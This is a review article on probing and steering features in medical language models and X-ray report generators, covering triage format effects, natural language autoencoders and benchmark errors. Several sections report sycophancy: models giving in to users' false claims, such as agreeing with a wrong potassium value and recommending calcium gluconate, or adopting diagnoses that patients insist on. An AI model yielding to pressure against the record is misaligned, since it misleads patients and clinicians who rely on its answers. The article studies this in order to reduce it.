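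OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera then reran the scenarios on other models and argued that much of the failure came from forcing the model to answer with a single letter. As Fraile Navarro and colleagues summarise the results in a later study, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models were right on an emergency asthma case 0–24% of the time when they had to pick a letter and 100% of the time in free text. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to pick a letter. Across all the cases the difference was much smaller, with 70.1% right in natural conversation and 63.6% in the structured format.

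The 51.6% probably comes from only four cases. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' version of the 60 cases, only four have the emergency department as the sole accepted answer. Four cases in 16 variations make 64 responses, and 33 of 64 is 51.6%. Consistent with this, epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that ChatGPT Health recognised stroke and anaphylaxis. If this reading is right and the asthma case is one of the four, the answer format on that case alone could change the 51.6% by up to 25 percentage points.

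But the answer format can't explain all the failures. When a case description played down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice rose almost twelvefold, epocrates reports. In the case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but still advised the patient to wait, according to DHInsights (2026). One referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* called the design rigorous and thought that the model's tendency to choose middle answers probably reflected its training data. The rerun shows that requiring a letter as the answer can produce such failures in general models, but it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT Health's own failures happened that way.

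### The same case in two formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues then looked inside three open models for the effect of the format. They kept the patient's message the same and either left it as an open question or added 50–60 tokens of instructions to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for a doctor's visit in the next few weeks, C for a visit within 24–48 hours, and D for the emergency department. Half of the 60 cases had two accepted answers. Two language models graded the free-text answers, and a clinician checked a sample of 16.

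They also trained probes on the dictionary features to recognise the 28 cases for which D was an accepted answer. One set of probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the patient's story, and another used its activation at the last token before the answer. In each cell, the first number is for multiple choice and the second for free text.

| Model | Accuracy | Cases under-triaged (of 60) | Urgency AUC, story | Urgency AUC, last token |
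|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% / 71.7% | 20 / 5 | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% / 71.7% | 4 / 8 | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% / 68.3% | 12 / 8 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

Free text helped only the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. In the 14 cases it got right only in free text, its multiple-choice answer was a visit in a few weeks, when the patient needed one within 24–48 hours. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues reassigned the letters to the four options in every other possible order, its accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to the free-text figure. The model mostly kept choosing the same content when the letters moved, so its errors were not simply due to a bias toward the letter B. Most of the gap between multiple choice and free text therefore came from the original assignment of letters to options.

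Free text didn't help with the clearest emergencies either. On the four cases where only D was acceptable, Gemma 3 4B was always wrong in both formats, and Gemma 3 12B got two right by letter and one in free text. Some free-text answers were also hard to grade because they gave conditional advice, which no single letter can express. For example, the 12B model's advice on symptoms of high blood pressure depended on the reading: the emergency department above 180/120, a same-day or next-day visit for 140–180, and a later appointment below that. The clinician judged three of the 12B model's four conditional answers appropriate.

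The three medical features chosen at each layer were almost always most active on the patient's story, and all were inactive at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt in all 60 cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format effect arises mainly when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer, rather than while it reads.

The first half of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. These models process text from left to right, so instructions that come after the story cannot change the activations on it. The medical features and the urgency probes therefore had to give practically the same readings on the story in both formats, as the paper partly acknowledges. Placing the instructions before the story would test whether the format changes how a model processes a case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried that order in Gemma 3 4B, but only to predict which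 cases would change between right and wrong.

The two formats can differ at the last token, but in both, urgency became harder to read there and the medical features were missing from the 20 most active features. The loss of a readable signal therefore can't by itself explain why the answers differ. In Qwen3-8B, the urgency AUC fell to chance, but the model still chose an accepted letter in 75% of the cases, so the information must still have been available to it. The dictionary, which failed to reconstruct about a third of the activation, may have lost the information, or the last few layers may have retrieved it from the story.

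### Describing an activation in words

Because a dictionary can miss things, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used a second instrument, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic. It replaces the list of features with a written description. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a short text $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the error

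$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

so the verbalizer earns a reward for descriptions that preserve what was in the activation. Nothing in this formula requires the text to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start both copies on summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each activation, and penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable language. The finished versions explain 60–80% of the variance.

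The advantage is that nobody has to name features afterwards. The main drawback is that the descriptions usually get the theme right but may invent details, such as naming a king whom a passage about a dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust claims more when they recur over neighbouring tokens. They also tested whether the descriptions relate to what the model does. While Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme on "rabbit", they changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time.

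Fraile Navarro and colleagues applied a public version to layer 32 of Gemma 3 12B and had two language models classify the descriptions. At the end of the patient's story, all 60 descriptions were mainly about medicine. At the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, all 60 were mainly about the quiz format, with medicine as a secondary subject. One description, for a patient asking about follow-up after surgery, included an invented detail about answer choices for "a moral/ethical dilemma".

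This matches the dictionary result that the answer instructions dominate at that point, as expected when the model has just processed 50–60 tokens of them. But every description still included medical content, even with the three medical features at zero. A feature at zero is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer represents medical information about the patient.

### Trying to undo the format effect

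Fraile Navarro and colleagues tried to change Gemma 3 4B's multiple-choice answers by steering at layer 29. They first removed the three features that best matched the difference between the formats, one of which fires on the word "next" in option B. This changed no answers. Then, at every token, they subtracted up to four times the average difference in activations between the two formats. Two of the 60 answers changed, both from a visit within 24–48 hours to one in the next few weeks, and both answers were acceptable for those patients.

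Unlike Basu and colleagues, Fraile Navarro and colleagues measured how far their interventions moved the activations. Removing the features changed the activations by about 0.4% of their length on average, and the strongest subtraction changed them by 6.7%. Both changes were small, and the strongest was again too weak to show where the output breaks down. The interventions also targeted the format, so they don't show whether strengthening an urgency signal would correct an under-triaged case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues plan to patch activations between the two formats at the last token, which would test more directly whether the difference in activations there causes the different answers.

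## Steering against invented facts and false agreement

Researchers have also steered models against hallucination and sycophancy, two faults that can make a fluent medical answer dangerous. A hallucination is a statement that neither the facts nor the text given to the model supports. For example, a model hallucinates if it says that a record lists an allergy to naproxen when the record lists one to the painkiller Percocet. Sycophancy is agreement with a user's wrong claim. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the record shows a normal blood potassium of 4.2 mmol/L, but the user insists that it is 6.2. The model agrees and recommends calcium gluconate, an emergency treatment for high potassium.

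*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes harmful changes in a model's answer (right to wrong) from welcome ones (wrong to right).

Current models still agree with patients who are wrong. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, gave nine models 1,391 cases in which a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Gemma-3-27B accepted a made-up disease half the time, and Sonnet 5 never did. Patients who disagreed without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis more often than most patients who named one. Much of the models' tendency to give way therefore seems to be a reaction to disagreement itself.

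The obvious remedy is to tell the model to stand firm. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) tested this on 20 models in 600 five-turn conversations with patients who pressed for unsafe advice. An instruction against sycophancy lowered the share of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so steering should reduce unsafe answers further to be worth the extra work.

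### Errors that came from the exam

Some apparent model errors are errors in the test. Liu, Liu and Wright gave OpenAI's o1 the 1,273 test questions of MedQA in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, June 2026), and the model got 63 wrong. They then looked up those 63 questions in their original question banks. Fourteen had lost a figure needed for the answer, such as a graph of pressure and volume in the heart. Another 12 were ambiguous, and the question banks had since corrected them. Together these make up 41% of o1's errors.

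That figure is a share of o1's errors, and the 26 questions are only 2% of the test. The true share of faulty questions may be higher, since nobody checked the ones where o1's answer matched the answer key. Leaving out the 26 raises o1's accuracy from 95.1% to 97.0%. For a model this strong, faulty questions account for a good part of the remaining errors on MedQA.

None of the answers from o1 or the smaller o3-mini mentioned a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of the 26 questions. Answers from a later model, GPT-5.2-pro, did so for six. Answering a question about a missing graph without mentioning that it is missing comes close to hallucination.

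Two of the researchers sorted the remaining 37 errors into types by reading o1's written reasoning:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing information | 11 | Stressed asbestos exposure and neglected heavy smoking, weight loss and anaemia in a man with lung cancer |
| Choosing treatment | 11 | Chose griseofulvin for a fungal infection when guidelines recommend itraconazole |
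| Diagnostic reasoning | 9 | Started heparin after a brief stroke-like attack before imaging the brain's blood vessels |
| Basic principles | 6 | Misunderstood what a p-value assumes |

The types describe what o1 wrote, which may differ from how it reached the answer.

### Strengthening features for reasoning

Outsiders can't steer o1, so Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its layer 19, using general conversations, general reasoning texts and reasoning that had led to correct answers on MedQA's training questions. They then ranked the features by ReasonScore, which is higher for features that fire near many of the words typical of reasoning, not just one or two. They strengthened the features at two settings, 2 and 4, and had GPT-5-mini count the hallucinations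 in the model's reasoning.

| Test | Strength | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning | Hallucinations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | none | 56.8% | 1,682 | 2.61 |
| | 2 | 59.7% | 1,886 | 2.56 |
| | 4 | 58.9% | 2,912 | 2.66 |
| MedMCQA | none | 50.5% | 1,287 | 2.20 |
| | 2 | 52.2% | 1,500 | 2.38 |
| | 4 | 52.5% | 2,457 | 2.16 |
| PubMedQA | none | 70.8% | 670 | 1.06 |
| | 2 | 73.9% | 861 | 1.08 |
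| | 4 | 73.7% | 2,187 | 0.96 |

At strength 2, accuracy rose by about 3 points on MedQA and on PubMedQA, which asks about the findings of research abstracts. The smaller gain on MedMCQA could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Strength 4 brought little or no further gain and made the reasoning much longer, more than three times as long as normal on PubMedQA.

Steering did not reduce hallucinations, and the only significant change was an increase on MedMCQA at strength 2. A physician agreed with GPT-5-mini on 96 of 100 claims it had flagged as hallucinations, but nobody measured how many it missed, so the true number of hallucinations is probably higher. At best, steering slightly improved the model's accuracy without making its reasoning more truthful.

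Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The study describes the steered features as "top-performing", and it ranked features by their accuracy after steering on the same questions. If the reported gains come from features chosen in this way, luck could account for them. Suppose that steering with a useless feature changes one answer in five, equally often for better and for worse. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so on MedQA the best of 100 useless features would appear to gain

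$$2.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.2}{1273}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points. A comparison with random features would help to settle the matter, and Liu and colleagues leave it to future work. They also report only net accuracy, so the number of right answers that steering spoiled is unknown.

Longer reasoning could be another explanation. Liu and colleagues reject it because, at any given steering strength, longer answers were not correct more often than shorter ones. But a model probably writes more about harder questions, which would hide any benefit of length. A simple test would be to ask the unsteered model to reason for longer.

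*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also gives reason to doubt that these are features for reasoning. The study examined layer 19 of the same model with a different dictionary. The researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text and inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each one into ordinary text. This activated 77 or 59 of the features, depending on which collection of reasoning they used. A language model then tested 40 of the remaining features by trying to write text without reasoning that activated them and to paraphrase real reasoning so that it no longer did. None of the 40 passed this test.

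This was a strict standard, and Ma and colleagues chose their features by a different method. But ReasonScore selects features that activate near reasoning words, so it is even more likely to find features for the words themselves. Strengthening those could make the model write "wait" and reconsider more often, which would explain the longer answers and might help a little. It would not support the more ambitious names that Liu and colleagues gave their features, such as "protocol alignment". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that any group of features corrects the type of error it resembles.

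### Features for not knowing

A model that detected gaps in its knowledge could ask for more information instead of inventing an answer. In February 2025, a small hackathon team looked for features that track such gaps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Goodfire's dictionary for layer 19. The team asked the model two questions about each of several thousand diseases, then compared the features active when both answers were acceptable with those active when both were wrong.

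Features with labels such as "The assistant needs clarification or lacks sufficient information" were more common for unknown diseases than for known ones, most clearly for diseases that don't exist. No single feature reliably identified unknown diseases, because none activated on nearly all of them while activating on few known ones. On a separate set of exam questions, classifiers trained on the features detected likely hallucinations with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

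Steering added little, and the one reported success came from a feature labelled "Medical imaging techniques and procedures", which has no obvious connection with ignorance. At one strength it lowered the hallucination rate by about 6 points from its usual 26%, but at lower strengths it raised the rate to as much as 75%. A feature against recommending medical interventions, one of the most useful to the classifier, only increased hallucinations. The team reported no steering results for the features about needing clarification. With about 400 test questions and several features and strengths to choose from, an improvement of 6 points could easily be luck.

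### A wrong hint from colleagues

Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, studied sycophancy in MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma 3. They told the model, in each of the 1,273 MedQA questions, that most of its colleagues believed a particular wrong option was correct. The model switched from the right answer to the suggested one on 135 questions (10.6%).

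Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz first tried suppressing single features, choosing those that the remark strengthened most in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for layers 27 and 28. This restored none of the lost answers. They conclude that the hint is spread over many features and that the model routes it around any that are suppressed, citing an overlap of only 33% between the 100 most affected features in layers 26 and 27. But each layer has its own dictionary, and features with the same number in two dictionaries need not correspond, so a low overlap is expected anyway. The dictionaries were also made for ordinary Gemma 3 and used only 10 to 20 features per token, so the failure may be due to the dictionaries as much as to the model.

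Next they took the difference-of-means direction from prompts without the remark to prompts with it, and subtracted twice this direction at layer 29. This restored 21.9% of the lost answers. To measure the damage, they also steered the model on the questions without the remark, which it had answered correctly. It still answered 91.2% of them correctly. They then sorted the questions into two groups by how the remark shifted the activations and gave each group its own direction. This restored more of the lost answers (29.2%) but kept fewer of the right ones (73.0%).

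All four percentages fit a total of 137 questions, slightly more than the 135 reported. On that assumption, the counts are:

| Steering | Answers restored, with the remark | Right answers lost, without it |
|---|---|---|
| One direction for all questions | 30 | 12 |
| A direction for each group | 40 | 37 |

Fitting the direction to the type of question therefore gained 10 answers and lost 25. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz call the loss of knowledge a critical barrier to clinical use.

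Even steering with the single direction might do net harm in practice, because most answers need no correction. In 1,000 questions with the remark, about 106 answers would change to the wrong option, and steering would restore about 23 of them. If the model had 800 other answers right and steering made 3% of those wrong, it would lose 24 answers and cancel the gain. The real loss among such answers is unknown, but it may be smaller than in the table, since the answers that a hint can overturn are probably the model's least confident ones.

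All the hints in the experiment were wrong. The direction represents the difference between questions with a remark about colleagues and questions without one, so subtracting it would presumably also weaken the influence of colleagues who are right. The experiment also tested the direction on the same questions used to build it. A better test would use new questions, include correct hints, and compare steering with a plain instruction to ignore other people's opinions.

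### Steering only under pressure

Tripathi and colleagues try to protect correct answers by steering only when a detector finds a fault. Their method uses no sparse autoencoder. They prepared pairs of texts with the same patient record and question, one ending with an answer faithful to the record and the other with an answer that invents a fact or gives in to the user. They selected a few attention heads whose outputs differed between the two endings. For each head, the steering direction $v$ is the mean output on faithful endings minus the mean output on the others, scaled to length 1.

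Two detectors read the user's latest message, one for false claims and one for pressure. Each gives a score $s$ between 0 and 1, which sets how far the output $h$ of a head moves:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, s\, \rho(t)\, \sigma\, v$$

Here $\alpha$ is a fixed strength, $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies, and $\rho(t)$ makes the steering fade after the first few tokens of the answer. When both scores are zero, the model is unchanged.

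The main test used 200 discharge summaries based on MIMIC-IV, with three conversations about each. The user first asked a neutral question, such as which hospital service had treated the patient, then sent four increasingly forceful messages insisting on a false answer, the last of which cited a doctor named in the record. Without steering, MedGemma-1.5-4B gave in during 570 of the 600 conversations. With steering, it held out longer in 551 and gave in sooner in 12. Steered Gemma-3-12B held out longer in 487 and gave in sooner in 48.

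These aren't all complete successes, because a model that holds out longer may still give in eventually. But in a smaller test on ten records, the steered MedGemma resisted nearly every message, including the last. This effect is far larger than in any of the autoencoder experiments.

The task was also much easier, because the model only had to repeat what was in the record, and the strongest models did this without steering. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted every message in the ten-record test, although it adopted more than a tenth of the plausible wrong diagnoses in the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues. Defending a clinical judgement is apparently harder than defending a quotation from the record, and nobody has tested gated steering on clinical judgements. Tripathi and colleagues also gave the models only a simple system prompt, so an instruction to trust the record over the user might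 have had part of the effect.

The researchers also checked 600 ordinary questions per model that needed no steering. The false-claim detector triggered steering on about 4% of them and the pressure detector on about 2%. The steered answers were almost identical to the unsteered ones, with similarity scores above 0.99. Such scores would hardly change if a potassium value in an answer went from 4.2 to 6.2. However, few answers could have changed at all, because the detectors did not trigger steering on most questions.

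In a harder test, Tripathi and colleagues had users object correctly. In 100 conversations, they put a wrong answer in the model's earlier turn and had the user ask it to look at the record again. Gemma never refused to accept what was in the record, and MedGemma refused twice. However, the detectors did not identify the objections as justified, and MedGemma's false-claim detector gave them an average score of 0.993, close to the maximum. The models probably coped because the record contained the right answer. A patient who reports an allergy missing from the record would be a more worrying case, since steering towards the record could lead the model to dismiss the warning.

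### Corrected answers and spoiled ones

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, counted both kinds of change in a much larger test of single features. They used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries for two small Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, one of them medical. The features predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of about 0.72. After discarding features that mainly tracked the prompt's format, the answer letters or the topic, the researchers removed or strengthened the remaining ones individually. These are the results for changes made at the tokens of the question and the options:

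| Features | Interventions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 41,280 | 35 | 36 |
| Random | 28,545 | 8 | 13 |

The selected features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random ones did, so they have some influence. But they made as many right answers wrong as they corrected, and more than 99% of the interventions did neither. The effects also changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

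In the medical experiments too, the most successful interventions acted on reasoning words, a remark about colleagues or a user's insistence, and had little to do with diseases. This makes sense for sycophancy, because a model that abandons a right answer already had the medical knowledge it needed.

Steering towards firmness or longer reasoning adds no information about which answer is right, so it can make the model keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. Gated steering has the best record on answers that were already right, mainly because it is not applied to most of them. Its safety therefore depends on the detectors that trigger it, which so far respond to justified objections as well as false ones.

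## Features in models that write chest X-ray reports

A vision-language model that writes X-ray reports can invent findings, such as fluid around a lung when the image shows none. Its image encoder, a neural network separate from the language model, divides the X-ray into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. An adapter converts these lists into the format of the language model's tokens. The language model processes these image tokens together with the text of the request and writes the report. MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model for chest X-rays, turns each image into 1,369 tokens, usually far more than the text takes up.

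Researchers can attach a sparse autoencoder to the image encoder, where the features represent only the image, or to the language model's residual stream, where they also reflect the request and the report written so far.

### Features from the image encoder

*An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues, 2024) describes SAE-Rad, a system that writes reports using features from an image encoder. The encoder, Rad-DINO, summarises an X-ray as a single list of numbers, which SAE-Rad splits into 49,152 features. A language model named a feature by reading the radiologists' reports for the images that activated it most. For a new X-ray, the language model combined the names of the active features into a report.

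SAE-Rad scored 37.2 on a measure that checks each sentence against the radiologist's report. CheXagent, a vision-language model trained on 1.1 million X-rays, scored 36.9, and MAIRA-2 scored 50.4. Copying the report of the most similar training image scored 30.0, so the features gave a modest improvement.

Abdulaal and colleagues also tested two features by training an image generator to redraw an X-ray from the encoder's summary. Strengthening the pacemaker feature made a pacemaker appear in the generated image, and suppressing the feature removed it. The feature for an enlarged heart worked the same way.

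### What the features of MAIRA-2 respond to

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) attached a Matryoshka autoencoder to layer 15, in the middle of MAIRA-2's language model. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, 256 of which are active per token. They trained it on about 158,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR that were also used to train MAIRA-2.

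They kept only the last token of each image, because the earlier ones represent only part of it, and dropped the fixed parts of the prompt. This left about 220 tokens per case, at most three of them from images. The dictionary therefore mainly describes how the model represents text about an X-ray, although the text tokens can also carry information from the image.

Bouzid and colleagues also reversed the sizes of the nested groups by mistake, so the innermost group was the largest, with half of the features. This weakened the pressure to learn broad features, and they think it slightly reduced how many features were interpretable.

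GPT-4o named the features from text alone, with a placeholder for each image, because researchers had questioned how well such models read X-rays. When it tested the names on new examples, only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing.

Even an F1 of 0.5 is a lenient standard, because when half of the examples are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). One feature, active on 87% of tokens, scored 0.67 with a description about detailed comparison with earlier images, which fits a large share of radiology reports. But a feature for something visible in the image that the text never mentions would probably get a poor description, so the 1.8% may understate what the dictionary contains.

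These are some of the features with better scores:

| Description, shortened | F1 | Active tokens, of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Placement or removal of a chest tube | 0.94 | 1,365 |
| Pacemaker | 0.85 | 831 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.84 | 5,922 |
| Change in disease since an earlier image | 0.79 | 30,532 |
| Findings described without comparison to earlier images | 0.79 | 98,759 |
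| The word "however" | 0.88 | 660 |
| Telephoning a finding to a doctor at once | 0.86 | 999 |

Many of the features are more specific than the standard labels for chest X-rays, with separate features for the position of a breathing tube and the removal of a chest tube. The 1.8% includes a feature for "however" and leaves out any medical feature with a vague description, so it is not the share of features that are medical, and its closeness to Shen's 2.4% means little.

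### Steering MAIRA-2

Bouzid and colleagues hoped steering could stop a model from reporting findings it often gets wrong or inventing notes about phone calls to doctors. They picked 67 features with good descriptions, favouring ones that seemed easy to steer, so their results are close to a best case. They added 10 units of each feature's direction at every token and generated reports for 7,906 cases. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and scored the intended and unintended changes from 0 to 1.

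Most features caused more unintended changes than intended ones. The best feature, for clear lungs, caused the intended change and no others in 11.3% of reports. The pleural effusion feature caused both intended and unintended changes in 27.4%. Features for rib fractures, scoliosis and telephone calls caused unintended changes in more than half of the reports and almost never caused the intended one. Across all features, about 35% of reports did not change.

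| Feature strengthened | Original report | Steered report | Intended / unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs | New shadow, possibly pneumonia | Clear lungs | 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Pleural effusion | No effusion, possible infection | Small effusion, possible partial lung collapse or infection | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| Telephone call | Fluid on the right, no air around the lung | Fluid on both sides, air around the right lung, no call | 0.1 / 0.7 |
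| Scoliosis | Normal | Calcified lymph nodes from "known sarcoidosis", wires from past surgery, no scoliosis | 0.0 / 0.5 |

The clear-lungs example received a perfect score for removing the mention of a possible pneumonia from the report. The score measures whether the feature does what its name suggests, so a report can score well even if the change makes it wrong about the patient.

Suppression had similar problems. With the pacemaker feature at −10, one report still mentioned the pacemaker but no longer mentioned the calcium deposits in the aorta. Features that worked well when strengthened also tended to work well when suppressed (a rank correlation of 0.90). Features that were active more often in the training data tended to steer somewhat better.

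Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the features may mix several concepts, and that steering should target particular tokens. The second suggestion seems especially promising because they steered all 1,369 tokens of every image, although the dictionary was trained on only the last one. The steering was also strong. Activations at this layer have an average length of about 22, so if the directions have length 1, adding 10 units is a change of nearly half that length. They did not compare the features with random directions.

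### Boosting and suppressing features in three models

In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) chose features by their effect on errors and ignored the features' names. They studied RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write chest X-ray reports, and trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on each.

They counted errors with GREEN, a language model that compares a generated report with the radiologist's. They kept about 500 features per layer whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few, then removed each feature in turn while the model rewrote 100 reports. If errors fell, the feature became a candidate for suppression, and if errors rose, a candidate for boosting. If a feature was on both lists for different kinds of error, they suppressed it.

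For the final reports, they set the suppressed features to zero, doubled the boosted ones, and added a fraction $\alpha$ of the resulting change to the activation at four layers:

$$h' = h + \alpha\left[D(z') - D(z)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $z$ the original feature strengths and $z'$ the edited ones. The subtraction cancels the reconstruction error. For RadVLM, $\alpha$ was 0.2, so each suppressed feature loses a fifth of its strength and each boosted one gains a fifth. $\alpha$ was 0.5 for the other two models. Higher values made the reports incoherent.

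The main measure of accuracy combines four weighted scores: GREEN (0.4), RadGraph (0.3), CheXbert (0.2) and BERTScore (0.1). RadGraph compares the findings and their relations, CheXbert compares 14 standard labels, and BERTScore compares the general meaning of the text.

| Model | GREEN | Combined score | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadVLM | 27.7 → 28.8 | 31.5 → 33.2 | 5.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 28.5 → 31.4 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 7.2% |
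| CheXOne | 22.3 → 24.9 | 25.0 → 29.2 | 17.0% |

The 17.0% gain for CheXOne can't be right. None of its four component scores rose by more than 11.7%, and a weighted sum can't rise proportionally more than its fastest-rising part. Applying the weights to the published component scores gives a baseline of 26.6 instead of 25.0 and a gain of about 10%. The improvement in GREEN was statistically significant in all three models, so the effect is real but modest. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say that fine-tuning achieves more but takes much more computation. For RadVLM, their method took about 27 hours of GPU time, compared with about 350 for reinforcement learning.

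### More complete reports with more false findings

The average score can improve without the number of errors falling. These are the changes in RadVLM's errors on the MIMIC-CXR test set and on IU-Xray, a collection from Indiana University that was not used to choose the features. Each set has about 3,300 reports.

| Error | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | −654 | −850 |
| False finding | +1,112 | +223 |
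| Wrong location | +168 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | +72 | −65 |
| Wrong or missing comparison | −63 | −97 |
| Total | +635 | −713 |

On MIMIC-CXR, a method meant to reduce hallucination raised the number of false findings by 21%. GREEN improved anyway because of how it is calculated:

$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{errors}}$$

Suppose a report matches two findings, misses three and adds a false one. Its score is 2/6, or 0.33. If steering restores one missed finding but adds two more false ones, the report has three matches and five errors. Its score rises to 3/8, or 0.38, even though it has one more error than before.

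Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe this as more complete reporting with some repetition. The other accuracy scores also rose on MIMIC-CXR, which supports their description. Missing a collapsed lung is also worse than adding an unnecessary remark about a normal heart. In one IU-Xray case, the steered report mentioned a dialysis catheter and the position of its tip, which the original report had missed. In another, steering added fluid and partial lung collapse to a correct report on a patient who had neither. GREEN doesn't weigh errors by their danger to the patient, so the totals can't show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

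### Are the boosts really universal?

When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues looked at the text around the strongest activations, the boosted features seemed to reflect good radiology writing, such as describing old rib fractures and implanted devices or systematically reviewing the lungs, heart and bones. The suppressed features often responded to stock phrases, such as a closing list that rules out fluid and pneumonia whatever the image shows. This would explain why the boosted features were similar across the three models and the suppressed features were not, since any model trained on X-ray reports would learn the same good practices but pick up its own stock phrases.

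The evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests, because the researchers did not move any feature from one model to another. They took the 100 strongest boosts and the 100 strongest suppressors in each layer of each model, noted which of four kinds of error each feature mainly affected, and compared the proportions between models. The overlap was 0.65–0.75 for boosts and 0.41–0.58 for suppressors. Two models whose boosts all affect missed findings would have an overlap of 1.0 even if the features had nothing else in common. Missed and false findings make up 86% of RadVLM's errors, so one would expect many features in any similar model to affect mainly those.

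Some of the measured effects may also be noise. At layer 24, removing 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings, but it is hard to believe that nearly every feature prevents them. The researchers compared all the removals with the same 100 original reports, and if those had unusually few false findings, almost any change would look harmful. Another feature was active in only 152 of 9,951 reports, but removing it apparently added 23 missed findings in 100 reports. Unless activations below the researchers' threshold matter a lot, most of that increase must have another cause. Repeating the removals on a second set of reports would show which effects are stable. The results on the separate test sets don't depend on these interpretations, but those results would be more convincing with a comparison to randomly chosen features.

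### A feature for how a question is worded

X-ray models also answer questions, and the wording can change the answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) collected 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 paraphrases of them. Depending on the model and dataset, 3% to 37% of the paraphrases changed the answer. For example, MedGemma 4B answered yes when asked whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax, but no when asked about "radiographic evidence of a collapsed lung", which means the same thing.

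They looked for the cause in layer 17 of MedGemma 4B. The paper mistakenly names Gemma 2 as the base of both the model and the dictionary. Its appendix identifies the dictionary as gemma-scope-2-4b-it, which Google trained on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The "2" is the version of Gemma Scope. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives Gemma 3 as the model's base. The dictionary therefore fits MedGemma's base, but not the changes made by medical training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues blamed this mismatch for weak steering in the same model.

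In 158 cases where rewording a question clearly changed the model's answer, feature 3818 was among the features that differed most between the two wordings. Its activation was about 280–386 for formal questions such as "Is X present?" and 0–50 for "Can you see X?". The model tended to answer no to formal wording and yes to casual wording. The feature doesn't simply detect the word "evidence", since its activation was 342 for a formal question containing the word and 68 for a casual question containing it. But the formal questions were also longer and more complete than some of the casual ones ("Big heart?"), so the feature may respond partly to sentence structure.

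To test its influence, Sadanandan and Behzadan removed only the change in this feature from the activation for the paraphrase:

$$x' = x_{\text{para}} - (f_{\text{para}} - f_{\text{orig}})\,d$$

On average, this undid 44.8% of the shift in the model's score for yes minus its score for no. It restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. It barely changed the scores in another 158 cases where the answer had stayed the same.

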